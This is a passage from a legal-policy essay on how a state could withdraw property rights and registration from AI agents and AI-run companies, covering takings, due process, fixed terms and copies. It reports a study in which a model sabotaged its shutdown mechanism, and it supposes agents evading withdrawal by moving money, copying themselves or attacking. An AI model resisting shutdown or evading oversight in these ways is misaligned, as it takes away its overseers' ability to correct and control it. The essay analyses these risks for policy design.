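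### What happens to the $2 billion

The state could end the agents' power to acquire new assets with little legal risk. Under *Greenwood v. Freight Co.*, which governs A-corps, a company's property survives the repeal of its charter. To decide which powers ended with the charter, the U.S. Supreme Court asked what private persons could have done under general law without one.

Under this rule, an A-corp or its owners would keep the $1 million. The owners could also continue much of the business through an ordinary company, using the same software under a human manager's authority. Their claim for lost profits would therefore be weak, but the state would have achieved little. To reduce AI's role in the economy, it would need rules for ordinary companies as well.

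*Greenwood* is harder to apply to an AI that owns its assets directly because an AI, unlike a person, cannot own anything without the statute. A state could argue that the AI's ownership depends entirely on the grant and ends with it. That argument goes too far, because the money customers paid the AI was private property before they paid it. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which small shares in Native American land passed to the tribe when their owners died. Congress could regulate how the land was inherited, but it could not simply abolish the owners' right to pass it on.

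A legislature could return an agent to stage 1 without transferring its money to the state. When a child or an incapacitated adult cannot legally manage property, a guardian manages it and the person still owns it. The legislature could similarly remove the agent's capacity to manage assets and place those assets with the custodian for the agent's benefit.

The effect would then depend more on the custodian's instructions than on the label. If the custodian had to do whatever the agent asked, the agent would still control $1 million and the withdrawal would mostly change the paperwork. If the custodian could refuse every request, the agent would have lost the use of its money, and its lawyers would call that confiscation. The statute could take a middle course by letting the custodian pay the agent's debts and computing costs and approve other spending within a yearly limit.

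The state could also order the agents to sell. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred oil producers and refiners from operating petrol stations in the state, even though some would have to give up stations they already ran. Owners who must sell can usually keep the proceeds. With the $10,000 limit back in force, an agent with $600,000 of servers would need at least sixty transactions to sell them all. The repeal should lift the limit for winding-up sales or let the custodian make them.

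The state would still have a good case if it only banned sales and let agents keep their equipment. *Andrus v. Allard* (1979) concerned a federal ban on selling eagle feathers, including those people had acquired before the ban. The Supreme Court found no taking because the owners could still keep the feathers, give them away or charge people to see them. An agent would have more use for its servers than those owners had for their feathers, as long as it could still buy electricity.

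### The statute's wording and the people who relied on it

A no-property clause and a reserved power would strengthen the state's position on future capacity but would do little to justify taking the $2 billion. The reserved power should also name the body that may withdraw stage 2, given *North Carolina v. EPA*.

An 1831 Massachusetts law on repealing company charters protected any charter with a stated end date unless the company broke its terms, in effect treating the end date as a promise. The legislature had dropped this protection by 1860. If a modern statute gave AI agents five-year registrations without mentioning early withdrawal, someone could argue that the state had agreed to wait five years.

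The 6,000 firms have the clearest reliance interests. A ban on new contracts would not impair their existing ones. If the state cancelled those too, the firms could sue under the Contract Clause. At $10,000 per firm, they could be owed at most $60 million for undelivered goods, which the agents could easily pay. Some firms, such as a clinic whose appointments an agent manages, would lose more than the contract price, and a notice period would help them more than damages.

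A-corp owners would have a reliance interest in the money they had spent, but five years of operation would weaken it. Many would have earned their money back, and all would have invested under a clause that allowed withdrawal. Their strongest complaint would be that the state had encouraged them to buy equipment shortly before it ended stage 2, but that would normally entitle them to compensation only under the German approach.

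### The procedure due

If the legislature ended stage 2 for everyone, it would owe no agent a hearing. In *Greenwood*, the court treated the power to repeal charters "at the pleasure of the legislature" as a power to act without giving reasons. If the state's administrative law followed the federal model, an agency that ended stage 2 by regulation would have to explain its decision and consider how others had relied on stage 2.

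Removing one A-corp for misconduct would normally require notice and a hearing, sometimes before the removal takes effect. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) recounts *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which New York City had stopped welfare payments before recipients could contest the decision. The Supreme Court required a hearing beforehand because the recipients needed the money to live on. An AI that paid for its own computing could argue that freezing its account would similarly end its means of support. The argument would be weaker if somebody preserved the AI's weights and state during the freeze, because it could resume later.

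*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a study of licensing rules for AI models, advises policymakers to specify when the approval process begins and how much process a company gets if officials restrict a model's release. The same advice suits the model scheme. If all 2,000 agents demanded individual hearings at $5,000 each, the state would spend $10 million before withdrawing anything. The test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* weighs such costs, but a clear rule in the statute would avoid years of argument over how the test applies.

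### Drafting choices and what they cost in credibility

Fixed terms have worked fairly well. The oyster farm at Point Reyes closed after its forty-year permit ended, although its owner lobbied and sued. Terms can also be staggered. If 2,000 agents held five-year registrations with evenly spread end dates, about 33 registrations would expire each month. If the state stopped renewing them, half would expire within two and a half years without the state cancelling any.

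A fixed term can make an entitlement more credible while it lasts, because the state has said how long the holder can expect to keep it. The term offers nothing after it ends, so an AI in Salib and Goldstein's game has a reason to defect as the end date approaches. Staggering the end dates at least keeps all the AIs from reaching that point at once.

Automatic renewal should end, since it turned ten-year grazing permits into nearly permanent holdings. Without it, good agents would sometimes lose their registrations because an office was slow. If registrations came up for renewal every five years and officials missed 3% of them, the added risk would be about 0.6% a year. That is one fifth of the risk an AI could tolerate in the game if each round lasted a week. Officials could reduce this risk by deciding a year before expiry, which would give agents time to correct mistakes.

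Stricter limits on transfer and borrowing than those on Quebec's later taxi permits would prevent most of the harm seen in New York. An A-corp could evade a ban on selling registrations if its owners sold the whole company. The statute would therefore have to require a new application whenever control of the company changed, much as the FCC must approve the transfer of a radio licence.

These limits would do little damage to the state's credibility with AIs, which need to trade but do not need to sell their registrations. They would do more damage with investors, who could not sell early and would demand higher returns. The state would also lose the market price that could show how likely people thought withdrawal was.

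A wind-down period protects counterparties and makes withdrawal less threatening to the holder, so it adds credibility. Six months would probably be enough for contracts of up to $10,000, although Roman creditors had a year and Delaware allows three years. But an agent could use the time to move its money, copy itself elsewhere or, if it were capable enough, attack. The state could reduce this danger by putting a human receiver in charge on the day it announced the withdrawal. The agent could then advise the receiver but not spend anything.

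Setting compensation in advance is the most expensive option and gives the state the most credibility with firms. The state could promise to refund equipment costs that an owner could not recover, up to $40,000 per agent, or at most $80 million for 2,000 agents. The promise is worth less if a later legislature must approve the money, so the state could collect it beforehand. A fee of $8,000 per agent per year would raise $80 million in five years if all 2,000 were registered from the start. A private trustee should hold the fund, because a legislature short of money might spend it if the state held it.

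The $40,000 would do little to reassure a capable AI that expected to lose its $1 million. A clear rule that agents keep what they have earned, under a custodian if necessary, would reassure it more and could cost the treasury nothing. The legislature would have to give up the option of seizing wealth from law-abiding AIs, and some voters might see such seizures as the main reason for withdrawing stage 2. The legislature could still tax that wealth under rules announced beforehand.

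### How AI holders differ

Ranchers and taxi drivers built up their holdings over years. AI agents might do so much faster, but this is conjecture, since no AI has yet owned property in its own name. An agent that started with $10,000 would reach the $1 million cap in a little over three years if its money doubled every six months, and in less than seven months if it doubled every month. A review after five years could come too late. The statute could require an earlier review if all agents' combined holdings passed a set amount, such as $500 million.

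There is better evidence about copying. *How to Count AIs* cites a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, whose developer says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one task. Copies could defeat the asset cap, because ten registered copies of one agent could together hold $10 million. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect the cost of registering and funding each new company to discourage this, but it might not if an extra registration were worth much more than the fee. Counting all agents with the same owner as one holder would work for A-corps but not for AIs without an owner.

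Whether other copies exist may also affect how an AI reacts to withdrawal. In 2025 Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of its first 100 trials. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that no other copy existed. These experiments tested shutdown in a laboratory, not loss of property, but they suggest that officials should say clearly whether withdrawal would end an agent's registration or the agent itself.

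Copies could cause a more ordinary problem after withdrawal. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists the risk that an agent keeps acting through its sub-agents after its authority has ended, for example because a programme has closed. Cancelling the agent's key would stop new payments only if banks and suppliers checked the key each time. If a sub-agent had already placed an order, someone would still have to work out who owed what.

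Cheap litigation has already begun, though by people rather than AIs. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, and reports that the share has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. AI-detection software makes mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain. The pending *Nippon Life* case will test whether an AI company is liable for practising law without a licence when its chatbot helps write such filings.

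AI-run companies would not automatically share this advantage. Federal courts let a company appear only through a licensed lawyer, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993). An A-corp could have AI do most of the legal work but would still need a lawyer to sign it. Whether an AI that owned property directly could represent itself is unknown, and a legislature could settle that in the first statute.

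The idea that AIs could lobby cheaply and effectively is mostly conjecture. Ehrett reasonably argues that far more money would back legal rights for AI than ever backed rights for chimpanzees. The older cases show that a small, organised group can protect an entitlement for decades without software, as ranchers did. AI-run companies might organise more cheaply, and *Citizens United* would protect their political spending, but their opponents would have access to the same tools.

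Movement across borders is partly familiar, since companies already change their legal home when they dislike the law. In 2024, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company from Delaware to Texas after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package. *How to Count AIs* says that an A-corp registered in Delaware could deal with customers in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day, and expresses the hope that countries will eventually recognise each other's A-corps. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies that operate through software rules.

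Mutual recognition would make A-corps more useful and withdrawal less effective. If one state ended stage 2, an agent could register in another and keep selling to the same customers. It is unclear how many would do this, though an AI with no staff or factory could move more easily than Tesla did. The first state could seize servers inside its borders if they were dangerous, but it would have much less power over a lawful agent's foreign bank account. It could refuse to enforce its residents' contracts with AIs registered elsewhere, but that would also hurt the residents and might conflict with the Constitution's protection of interstate trade. An agreement among several states to end registrations together would work better, but each state would have to give up some independence.
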